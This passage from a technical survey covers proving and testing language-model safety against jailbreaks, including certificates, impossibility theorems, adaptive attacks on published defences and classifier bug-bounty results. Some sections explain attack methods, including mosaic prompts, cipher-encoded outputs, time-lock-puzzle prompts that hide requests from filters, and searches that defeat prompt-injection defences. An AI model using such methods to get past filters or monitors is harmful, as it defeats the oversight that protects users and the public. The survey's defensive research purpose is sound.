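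Before each token, SaP checks whether $h$ is in the safe region. If it isn't, SaP looks for the nearest vector that is, measuring distance by the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. Suppose $f(h)=h=(2,1)$, $\phi=(0.5,0.2)$ and $\xi=0.7$. Then $\phi^\top f(h)=1.2$, which exceeds the limit of 0.7. The smallest correction lowers the first coordinate by 1, and the model continues from $(1,1)$.

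In practice, SaP takes a few steps of a Lagrangian method to find an approximate correction. The limits apply to each response as the model writes it, so harmless responses to other prompts cannot offset a violation. But the limits are on features used as a proxy for harm, so a jailbreak whose activations stay within them passes unchanged, even if the response is dangerous.

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained on 80% of the attack strings from the three most effective attack methods, then evaluated against nine methods. SaP had a much lower average attack success rate than most of the other defences and preserved the original MMLU score.

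The region is an imperfect detector. It classified 91.2% of test examples correctly on Llama2-7B and 84.0% on Qwen2-1.5B, compared with 97.3% and 87.6% for an ordinary neural classifier of the same size. The preserved MMLU score does not settle whether the model over-refuses, since CAT preserved it too.

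## Proving that the constraint holds for every prompt

Testing a policy on a list of attacks can show that it violates the limit $d$, but a policy that passes may still fail on prompts outside the list. A proof has to cover every prompt in $X$. One could attempt a proof by checking every prompt, by drawing prompts at random and applying statistics, or by analysing the network mathematically. None of these methods yet works for a whole language model. Proofs do exist for filters that screen prompts before the model answers, but only against attackers who make limited changes to the text. There are also theorems that some guarantees are impossible, but these results depend heavily on their premises.

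### Enumeration and sampling

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which gives $128{,}000^{20}\approx10^{102}$ different prompts of 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words. Checking them all at a trillion per second would take about $10^{90}$ seconds, and the universe is less than $10^{18}$ seconds old. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a checker can't skip them because GCG's suffixes are gibberish too.

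Sampling takes less computation than proving that the constraint holds for every prompt. Suppose an evaluator draws 10,000 prompts independently from some distribution and finds no failures. If the failure rate were $f$, the chance of this result would be $(1-f)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $f$ exceeds 0.03%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.03%. HC-RLHF's certificate is a more refined bound of this kind.

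A rate of 0.03% still allows 300 failures per million prompts, and an attacker who knows one of them can send it every time. The bound applies only to prompts drawn at random from the same distribution. A larger sample doesn't solve this, because ruling out even a single failure among the $10^{102}$ prompts would take about $3\times10^{102}$ uniform random draws, which is more work than checking every prompt.

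### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification tries to prove a property of a network for all inputs. Much of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which output $\max(z,0)$. If a verifier fixes which units are positive, the network becomes linear, and standard methods quickly find the worst input. But with $n$ units, there are up to $2^n$ combinations of positive units to check.

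Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard, like the worst RCMDPs, but that checking a proposed violation is easy, since one run of the network is enough. The link to the 3-SAT puzzle is short. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "A or not B or C" then has the value

$$1-\max\big(1-a-(1-b)-c,\;0\big),$$

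which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. A network that adds up these values counts the true clauses. Proving that its output always stays below the number of clauses proves that the puzzle has no solution. (The full proof adds units to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so particular networks can be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each, although 300 units have about $10^{90}$ on/off patterns. A language model with 8 billion parameters has hundreds of thousands of comparable units and runs them on every token. Its attention layers also multiply activations together, so fixing the on/off pattern no longer makes the network linear. A proof about harm would have to cover the model's computation over a whole response and then the cost model's computation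 on that response.

Exact verification of modern architectures is still difficult to scale, according to *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025; not the Chen team behind SaP). Like most work on certificates for language models, the paper avoids analysing a network's weights by proving a property of a simpler system built around the network.

### Erasing what the attacker added

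Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, start with a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Their method, erase-and-check, protects this filter against an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request. To guard against suffixes of up to $k$ tokens, it does the following:

1. Run the filter on the full prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until $k$ tokens are gone.
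3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flagged any version.

If an attacker adds at most $k$ tokens to the end of a request $P$, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly $P$. So if the filter flags $P$, erase-and-check must also flag the attacked prompt, however the attacker chose the suffix. With $k=20$, 21 runs of the filter cover all $10^{102}$ possible 20-token suffixes.

If the system refuses every flagged prompt and the refusal's cost is below $d$, this proves $C(x')\le d$ for every $x'$ in $N(x)$, where $N(x)$ contains the request $x$ with up to $k$ tokens added. Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens added elsewhere, but the number of filter runs grows quickly. These are approximate figures for a 100-token prompt with $k=20$:

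| Where the attacker may add tokens | Filter runs |
| --- | --- |
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | more than $5\times10^{20}$ |

The certified figures come from AdvBench, a collection of about 500 harmful strings and requests. Kumar and colleagues certify 92% of harmful prompts with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a fine-tuned DistilBERT classifier. These are the rates at which the filters flag the original requests, and the theorem guarantees that the rates under attack are at least as high. The DistilBERT filter was also trained on AdvBench requests, so its rate could be lower on requests written in another style.

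A filter that flags every prompt would also get a certified score of 100%, so the results on harmless prompts matter just as much. In suffix mode with $k=20$, erase-and-check labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. Each shortened version of a prompt is another chance for a false alarm. For example, removing the last two words of "How do I kill a Python process?" leaves "How do I kill a", which could look harmful. To reduce such errors, Kumar and colleagues included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data.

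The certificate does not cover paraphrases, because the proof requires the attacked prompt to contain all of the original request. If an attacker replaces a word, erasing the replacement does not restore the original word. A translation or a Base64 encoding replaces nearly everything. The filter may still recognize such a prompt as harmful, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Long additions also require too many filter runs. A role-play jailbreak that puts 200 tokens before a 20-token request requires $k=200$ and about 44,000 runs. If the story continues after the request, there are two blocks to erase, which takes roughly two billion runs.

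### Smoothing over random edits

Randomized smoothing can also cover substitutions. A smoothed detector makes many randomly altered copies of a prompt, runs an ordinary detector $f$ on each one, and takes the average score $g(x)=\mathbb{E}[f(z)]$, where $z$ is a randomly altered copy of $x$. It flags the prompt if $g(x)\ge\tau$. Similar prompts share many altered copies, so their average scores cannot differ much.

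Suppose the alteration hides each token behind a mask with probability $m$, and the attacker replaces $k$ tokens. With probability $m^k$, the masks hide all $k$ replacements, and the copies of the original and the attacked prompt look the same. Copies that show at least one of the changed positions can contribute at most $1-m^k$ to the original's score. The remainder is the same for both prompts, so

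$$g(x')\;\ge\;g(x)-(1-m^k).$$

The certificate holds if the right-hand side is at least $\tau$. With $m=0.1$ and $k=2$, this requires $g(x)\ge0.99+\tau$, so the threshold must be tiny. Chen and colleagues set it to $4.6\times10^{-5}$, which means their detector flags a prompt if about one in 22,000 altered copies looks harmful. They chose this value using a set of benign prompts, so the rate at which the detector flags those prompts is not an independent estimate of how often it would flag harmless prompts in general. When they raised $\tau$ to 0.1 or 0.5, the average number of edits they could certify fell to zero. This follows from the formula, since at $m=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$ even one edit requires $g(x)=1$, which no finite sample can establish.

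Estimating $g(x)$ precisely enough took a million copies of each prompt. Even if the detector flagged all of them, the 99% lower confidence bound on $g(x)$ would be $1-4.6\times10^{-6}$, which limits $k$ for any detector. The last column gives the average number of edits certified in the paper's suffix tests.

| Masking probability | Highest possible $k$ | Average certified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.87 |
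| 0.25 | 7 | 6.57 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 12.35 |

The certified averages are already close to the maximum, so a better detector would add little. Raising the masking probability increases the certified number but hides more of the request from the detector. At a probability of 1, the certified number is infinite because the detector receives only the part of the prompt that is never masked.

In these tests, Chen and colleagues appended 20 copies of a padding string to each request, left the first ten tokens unmasked, and applied masks to everything after them. The certificate counts substitutions within this padded region and does not cover arbitrary suffixes an attacker adds.

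The numbers are smaller if the attacker may change any token in the prompt. The best token-level result was an average of 2.02 edits on 50 AdvBench requests, for a detector based on GPT-4o that used random replacement tokens instead of masks. For SmoothLLM, a 2023 method that alters individual characters, the average was 3.84 characters.

On such short requests, a correct detector could hardly do better than two tokens. Replacing one word turns "How do I poison my neighbour?" into "How do I thank my neighbour?", and the detector should then change its answer. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an attacker could change an average of 2.12 tokens before the harmful meaning might disappear. When they lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, their estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified number reached only 6.84 with masks and 6.62 with random replacements.

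Counting tokens works no better here than it did for Wasserstein balls, because any $k$ large enough to include a full translation of the request also includes harmless prompts.

Both methods certify a detector that reads the prompt. Chen and colleagues also describe a version for the model's own output, in which $f$ is 1 if a judge considers the response to an altered prompt safe. The same theorem applies, but they expect certifying outputs may remain difficult in practice.

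### How much harm one prompt can reach

A certificate for a single prompt would also be useful, since measuring its harm rate by sampling takes hundreds of responses. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, instead use the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. For a prompt $x$, they define harmful reachability as

$$H_L(x)=\sum_{y:\,J(x,y)=1}\pi(y\mid x),$$

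where $y$ runs over continuations of $L$ tokens and $J$ is a judge that outputs 1 for harm. With a cost of 1 for harmful text and 0 for the rest, this is $C(x)$ for responses of length $L$.

The full sum has too many terms to compute, so the paper's method, bounded continuation analysis (BCA), keeps only the most probable part of the tree. At each step it keeps the most probable tokens until they cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two tokens. After eight steps there are at most 256 continuations. Qwen2.5-7B classifies each one, and BCA adds up the probabilities of those classified as harmful.

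Call this total $h$, and let $u$ be the probability of everything BCA discarded. If the judge is right, then

$$h\;\le\;H_L(x)\;\le\;h+u.$$

Kapoor and colleagues report $h$, the lower end. If two tokens cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree keeps at least $0.99^8\approx92.3\%$ of the total, and $u$ is at most 7.7%. If they cover only 80% per step, the tree keeps 17%, so even if it contains no harmful continuations, the harm rate could be as high as 83%. BCA can therefore show that a prompt violates a 1% limit, but with these settings its coverage guarantee is too weak to show that a prompt meets the limit.

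The judge also sees only eight tokens. A continuation such as "Sure, here are the steps you need" contains no harmful information yet, so the judge has to predict what comes next. Its predictions are informative: when Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 full responses to each of 540 prompts and evaluated them with a different judge, the rank correlation with $h$ was between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models tested.

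The method also finds differences that a simple refusal test misses. All four models refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests when decoding always picked the most likely token. The probability of harmful output in the tree was between 0.002 and 0.004 for three models, but 0.211 for Mistral-7B.

When an attacker can change the prompt, Kapoor and colleagues use the highest $h$ among the prompts tried so far. With 18 jailbreak templates, this maximum was 0.144 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.782 for Mistral-7B and about 0.91 for two Qwen models. These values are lower bounds on the worst case over $X$, since a prompt outside the 18 templates could score higher.

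### Does every model have a jailbreak?

A policy that refuses every prompt can meet the worst-case constraint, so any theorem that jailbreaks are unavoidable must have a premise that excludes this policy. Identifying that premise helps show which models the theorem covers.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of a badly behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved one $P_+$:

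$$P=w\,P_-+(1-w)\,P_+,\qquad w>0.$$

A scoring function rates behaviour from $-1$ to $+1$. The theorem assumes that the expected score of $P_-$ is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. It also assumes that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that a sentence from $P_-$ favours $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\Delta$ nats on average. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, with a length in sentences of

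$$\frac{1}{\Delta}\Big(\log\frac1w+\log\frac1\epsilon+\log4\Big).$$

The attacker builds the prompt from sentences that $P_-$ would produce, and each one is evidence that the text comes from $P_-$. Suppose $\log(1/w)=18$ and $\Delta=5$, which are within the ranges the paper estimates for LLaMA models. The odds of $P_-$ start at about 1 to 66 million. Four typical sentences add 20 nats to the log-odds, which raises the odds to about 7 to 1. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of 4.3 sentences. If $P_-$ were about 160,000 times rarer, the attacker would need only 2.4 more sentences.

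Other defences in the paper also lengthen the attack without preventing it. Sampling 100 responses and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence to the attack in this example. A fixed system prompt increases the required attack length in proportion to the prompt's own length. In an experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, the model's behaviour changed after about as many sentences as the theory predicted. Wolf and colleagues represented the bad component with a copy of the model that they had fine-tuned to behave badly.

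The theorem doesn't apply to a policy that refuses everything, because that policy has no component like $P_-$. It also doesn't apply to a policy that, after every prompt, refuses 99.9% of the time and responds harmfully otherwise. If that policy had such a component, a long enough prompt would make the component dominate, and the refusal rate would not stay at 99.9%. The abstract describes the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, within the limits of the framework, but the theorem also requires a component that stays harmful whatever the prompt. Pretraining on text by many kinds of authors makes such a component plausible, but Wolf and colleagues assume it exists and don't prove that a trained model must contain one.

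Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split each prompt into a concept, such as making a bomb, and a query, which is the wording around it. The attacker can change only the query. For one harmful concept, suppose there are $n$ possible responses, of which $n_h$ are harmful. The model counts as jailbroken if the harmful ones have a total probability of at least $p$. An adversary who can move the output distribution by a distance $\epsilon$ towards harm succeeds with a probability of at least

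$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big),\qquad a_\epsilon\approx\frac{n_h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}+\sqrt{n-1}\;\epsilon,$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function.

The term $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ is roughly the share of all output distributions that are safe and out of the adversary's reach. With 1,001 responses, 31 of them harmful, and $p=1\%$, this share is about $10^{-10}$ even at $\epsilon=0$, so a model with a randomly chosen output distribution would almost certainly be unsafe.

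Safety training does not produce a distribution uniformly at random, though, and the factor $\gamma_s$ accounts for this. It is the highest density that training gives to any distribution in the safe region, relative to a uniform choice. If training always ends in that region, $\gamma_s$ must be at least about $10^{10}$, which makes the bound zero or negative. The theorem therefore proves that jailbreaks are likely unless training concentrates models in a very safe region, which is a weaker claim than its title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable". Su and colleagues state this condition themselves.

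They also explicitly assume that the model doesn't give every request the same response, which excludes constant refusal. But the formal version only requires harmful responses to have some probability, so a model that refuses every harmful concept 99.99% of the time, whatever the query, could satisfy it. The adversary could then barely change the output, and the bound would again guarantee nothing.

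### Can a filter catch every attack?

The other two papers are about filters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, begin with Rice's theorem from computability theory. It implies that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted, unless the rules permit all behaviours or none. This would rule out a perfect filter for malware, but they acknowledge that the theorem does not technically apply to real systems with bounded inputs and memory. The theorem also rules out only filters that are right in every case. A filter that blocks every program it cannot analyse can be wrong only by blocking permitted programs.

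Their own theorem does cover bounded outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher, and that a forbidden text stays forbidden when encoded if the user can decode it. For any permitted string, such as "hello", and any forbidden one, such as a recipe for a poison, some reversible transformation swaps the two. Without information about which transformations the user can undo, the filter must forbid "hello" too, because it might be the encoded recipe. The same argument applies to every string, so the filter must permit either all strings or none.

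Refusing everything is consistent with this conclusion, since nothing is then permitted, but it violates the assumption that the model applies any transformation on request. A refusal that is the same for every prompt contains no information about the recipe, whatever cipher the user has in mind. The theorem also covers only filters that judge the output string alone, whereas a cost model $c(x,y)$ takes the prompt as input too and may be able to detect the instructions for the cipher. The result is therefore a limit on output filters for models that apply any requested transformation, and it leaves open whether training can make a policy refuse to encode a harmful answer.

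Glukhov and colleagues describe another attack that a separate limit for every prompt does not address. In a mosaic prompt attack, the user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assembles them. A keylogger attack, for example, needs a program that records keystrokes, a program that sends a file, and an email that asks someone to install a program. Each response can meet the limit $d$ while the combination is harmful. Constant refusal prevents this too, but a policy that answers useful requests can't easily predict which pieces somebody will combine.

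*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about filters that read the prompt. The result relies on a four-step attack that uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long computation.

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits.
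2. An ordinary text generator needs random bits to choose its words. The attacker feeds it these bits, and it writes a normal-looking prompt.
3. The target model works backwards from the words to the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. A filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

Solving the puzzle means computing $r^{2^t}$ modulo $n$, where $n$ is the product of two primes. Without the primes, the best known method is to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times. With $n=55$, $r=2$ and $t=10$, ten squarings give 16. Someone who knows that $55=5\times11$ can reduce the exponent modulo $4\times10=40$. This reduces $2^{10}$ to 24, and $2^{24}$ is also 16 modulo 55. The reduced exponent stays below 40 however large $t$ gets, so increasing $t$ adds much less work for the attacker, who knows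 the primes, than for everyone else.

The theorem requires the filter to let innocent prompts through with high probability, which rules out a filter that rejects everything. Because the theorem claims only that filtering fails for some model, a model that refuses everything is still possible. The model for which filtering fails contains a routine for decoding hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. A developer running constrained training chooses the policy and has no reason to choose that model.

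The result is more relevant to a company that buys a model it cannot inspect and relies on a fast filter. A milder form of the problem already exists whenever a model can read an encoding that its filter cannot. Two further theorems cover filters with any polynomial running time, but they require the model and the attacker to cooperate through a shared secret key or a public key. A third covers filters that rewrite prompts and links them to watermarks that survive editing.

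For output filters, Ball and colleagues prove that any model $M$ has a counterpart $M'$ whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from the outputs of $M$, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. A filter that blocked everything would stop $M'$, but it would also stop $M$. Harmfulness here is defined by a specially constructed function that solves a puzzle hidden in the text, and neither the model nor the filter can compute it.

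Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from inside the model. This supports training the constraint into the policy rather than relying on a separate filter, like the one erase-and-check certifies, but they do not prove that such training can succeed.

### What the proof would be about

All of these results take some definition of harm as given. Erase-and-check uses the label from Llama 2 or DistilBERT, and BCA uses Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. Wolf and colleagues assume that every sentence has a true score. Su and colleagues assume that every response is either harmful or safe, but they also point out that the perception of harm depends on culture, law and social norms.

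In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) apply the methods of cryptography to language models and leave the same gap. A security proof in cryptography begins with an exact definition of a break. Their framework defines a break with a predicate $\phi$, which returns true if a result is helpful and harmless. They can split $\phi$ into parts and prove how the parts combine, but they take $\phi$ itself as given. They note that users, developers and regulators may disagree about $\phi$.

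Some rules have exact definitions. Glukhov and colleagues discuss checking whether a response contains a string from a forbidden list, and restricting the model to a list of approved responses. An encoded answer gets past the forbidden list. The approved list gives a guarantee but lets the model say very little. For a model that uses tools, ordinary software can enforce a rule such as "send email only to addresses in the contact list". That rule holds for every prompt, including jailbreaks, but the model could still send something harmful to a contact.

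Constrained fine-tuning defines harm by the cost model $c$, which misclassified some responses in Safe RLHF and appeared more lenient than GPT-4 in RePO's tests. A proof that $C(x)\le d$ for every prompt would show only that the fine-tuned model's responses have a low expected cost according to $c$. It would not correct the errors in $c$, so an attacker could still look for harmful responses that $c$ scores too low.

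## How trained and deployed models fare against adaptive attackers

Nobody can yet prove that a language model keeps its harm below a limit on every prompt, so the evidence for a defence comes from attacks that fail against it. A benchmark's fixed list of attacks contains only some of the prompts an attacker could send, so its score is a lower bound on the model's vulnerability, as long as the judge labels responses correctly. The true figure may be close to the score or far above it.

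An adaptive attack raises this lower bound by using the defence's responses to choose the next prompt. How far it rises depends on the attacker's budget, skill and knowledge of the defence.

### Twelve defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work:

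- a language model that learned to write attacks by reinforcement learning, in 32 sessions of five tries per target, after reading the method section of the defence's own paper
- an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario
- an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes
- a gradient-based attack, for one defence only

Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the twelve. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

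Three of the defences fine-tune the model on adversarial examples: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Circuit breakers failed on 100% of HarmBench requests under the reinforcement-learning attack. Hu and colleagues' five attacks had together succeeded on 94% of a different set of requests. StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads for a user. StruQ failed in every case tested.

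MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.3 70B, so it can be compared directly with the original model. The table gives results on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistants that use tools such as email. The fixed attack is the benchmark's own template. The last column counts only scenarios where the search succeeded.

| System | Fixed attack | Automated search | Median queries to first success |
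| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini-2.5 Pro with the PIGuard filter | 0% | 71% | 46 |

MetaSecAlign's training seems to cut the fixed attack's success rate by six sevenths. It barely lowers the success rate when the attacker searches for an attack that works, although the search takes 37 queries instead of 14. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time but failed under search in three quarters of the scenarios.

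Nasr and colleagues compare these results with early work on images, where training on precomputed or weak attacks also failed to generalize. They note that only searching for attacks inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack searched for. CAT, MixAT, DAT and AdvGame search during training, but none is among the twelve. The evidence on them comes from general-purpose attacks, so figures such as the 36% success rate against DAT's Llama model are lower bounds too.

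Data Sentinel, a detector for planted instructions, is the closest of the twelve defenses to min-max training because its developers fine-tuned it against simulated adaptive attacks. The reinforcement-learning attack got past it in every case. Data Sentinel is a filter, not a policy, so this result doesn't settle how a policy trained the same way would do. It does show that a min-max objective doesn't protect against later attacks that the inner search missed.

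The test of circuit breakers also gave the attacker an advantage, because it used the model's token probabilities, which someone typing into a chat window cannot see. Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on compute because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort that would take.

### Attempts, knowledge and people

Their data can still be used to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In one scenario of the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against a version of Gemini-2.5 Pro with no defence. With MELON, which runs the model a second time to check for planted instructions, 0.4% succeeded. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker with an 11.1% success rate has an 86.5% chance of at least one success after 17 attempts. At 0.4%, reaching the same chance takes about 500 attempts. By this estimate, MELON multiplies the number of attempts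 needed by roughly 30, which is a real gain but does not prevent the attack. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they would probably need fewer attempts in both cases.

Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. The automated search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3 70B with no information about the defence, and in 95% when the attacker had MELON's paper and implementation.

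As a group, people did better than the automated search. In the 29 scenarios both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in each. The comparison favours people because hundreds of them could try each scenario, while the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

### Classifiers around the model

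Companies that deploy large models rarely rely on the model's training alone. Anthropic adds Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that monitor a conversation and stop the response if it appears harmful. Language models generate training examples for the classifiers from a "constitution", a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set the classifiers' thresholds $\tau$ by solving a small constrained problem of their own:

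$$\max_\tau\;\Pr(\text{block}\mid\text{jailbreak})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr(\text{block}\mid\text{ordinary prompt})\le e.$$

The actual procedure used several limits, on different sets of ordinary prompts. These limits apply to over-refusal, so checking them needs no attack search, as with DALE. The share of jailbreaks blocked is only an estimate from the attacks in the test set.

The main target was the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on the vast majority of harmful queries in a domain. Anthropic invited 405 people to look for one, and about 183 of them actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 per report. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

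The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required detail similar to the unguarded model's answers, no report answered more than five.

The human testers attacked a system that was unfit for public use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with different rules covering only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of a set of unfamiliar jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%, but that set was automated and fixed in advance. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the earlier system, not on the version with an acceptable refusal rate.

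Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the competition's prompts on other configurations. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with an output classifier as well. The rate without safety training is low partly because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions. Even so, safety training lowered the rate much less than the classifiers did.

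### The second generation

Further testing found jailbreaks that the first design missed, partly because its output classifier evaluated responses without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an "exchange" classifier that evaluates the prompt and response together. To save compute, they then added a smaller classifier that screens conversations first and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier instead of refusing them.

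In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds almost no computation. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small classifier. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the scores from both stages.

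Red-teamers tried to get each version to answer eight target questions. The table counts a jailbreak as "high-risk" if it gets the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and as universal if it gets the model to answer all eight.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Added compute (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused |
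| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. The final system refuses one request in 2,000. If the first row's overhead was close to the 23.7% in the earlier paper, the system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

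The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on robustness. The new system had one successful attack in 198,000 queries, a lower rate than the other system's 13 in 695,000. But if both were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new system would still occur about 15% of the time. The queries are also not independent, and the questions and payments changed between some of the tests.

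Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The zero from the programme's 569,000 queries is therefore also a lower bound.

A successful jailbreak can still leave the attacker with a weaker model. Two attacks of the kind that got past the first design reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The difference between the two suggests that a better attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

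### What outside testers find

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the developers. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

That increase does not extend to every kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A single robustness score for the model would hide this roughly 30-fold difference. The speaker attributes improvements in robustness to developers' effort and investment, not to more capable models.

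Low success rates per attempt are common in this kind of testing. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* describes 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, or about one for every 29, and all the models were vulnerable.

FAR.AI has tried to measure attackers' effort in money. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain.

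| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

If 1,000 random combinations all fail, an evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such combinations work. This gives little evidence about new attacks designed for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI calls its own standard a minimum.

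More recent results support the same conclusion. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the security company Gray Swan launched after the November 2026 releases. Within 15 attacks, prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fifteen attacks is a small number compared with the median of 37 queries before the first success against MetaSecAlign. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

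### What the developers report

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques, so the result is some of the clearest evidence that training can make a deployed model itself more robust. Other layers of the system have to stop the 8.5% that the model doesn't refuse.

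Later models do not always keep such gains. In its November 2026 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance."

Safeguards did much better in an adaptive test of the same generation, but against a different kind of attack. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* is about attempts to extract a model's private reasoning, which a competitor could use as training data. Strong automated attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI ran both the attack and the defence, and these results don't measure how often attacks produce harmful answers.

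Anthropic releases its strongest model in two forms, Fable with strict safeguards for everyone and Mythos with looser ones for vetted organizations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the strength of that finding depends on how thorough the search was. According to the card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because of the model's cyber capabilities, knowing that the classifiers would block some harmless work.

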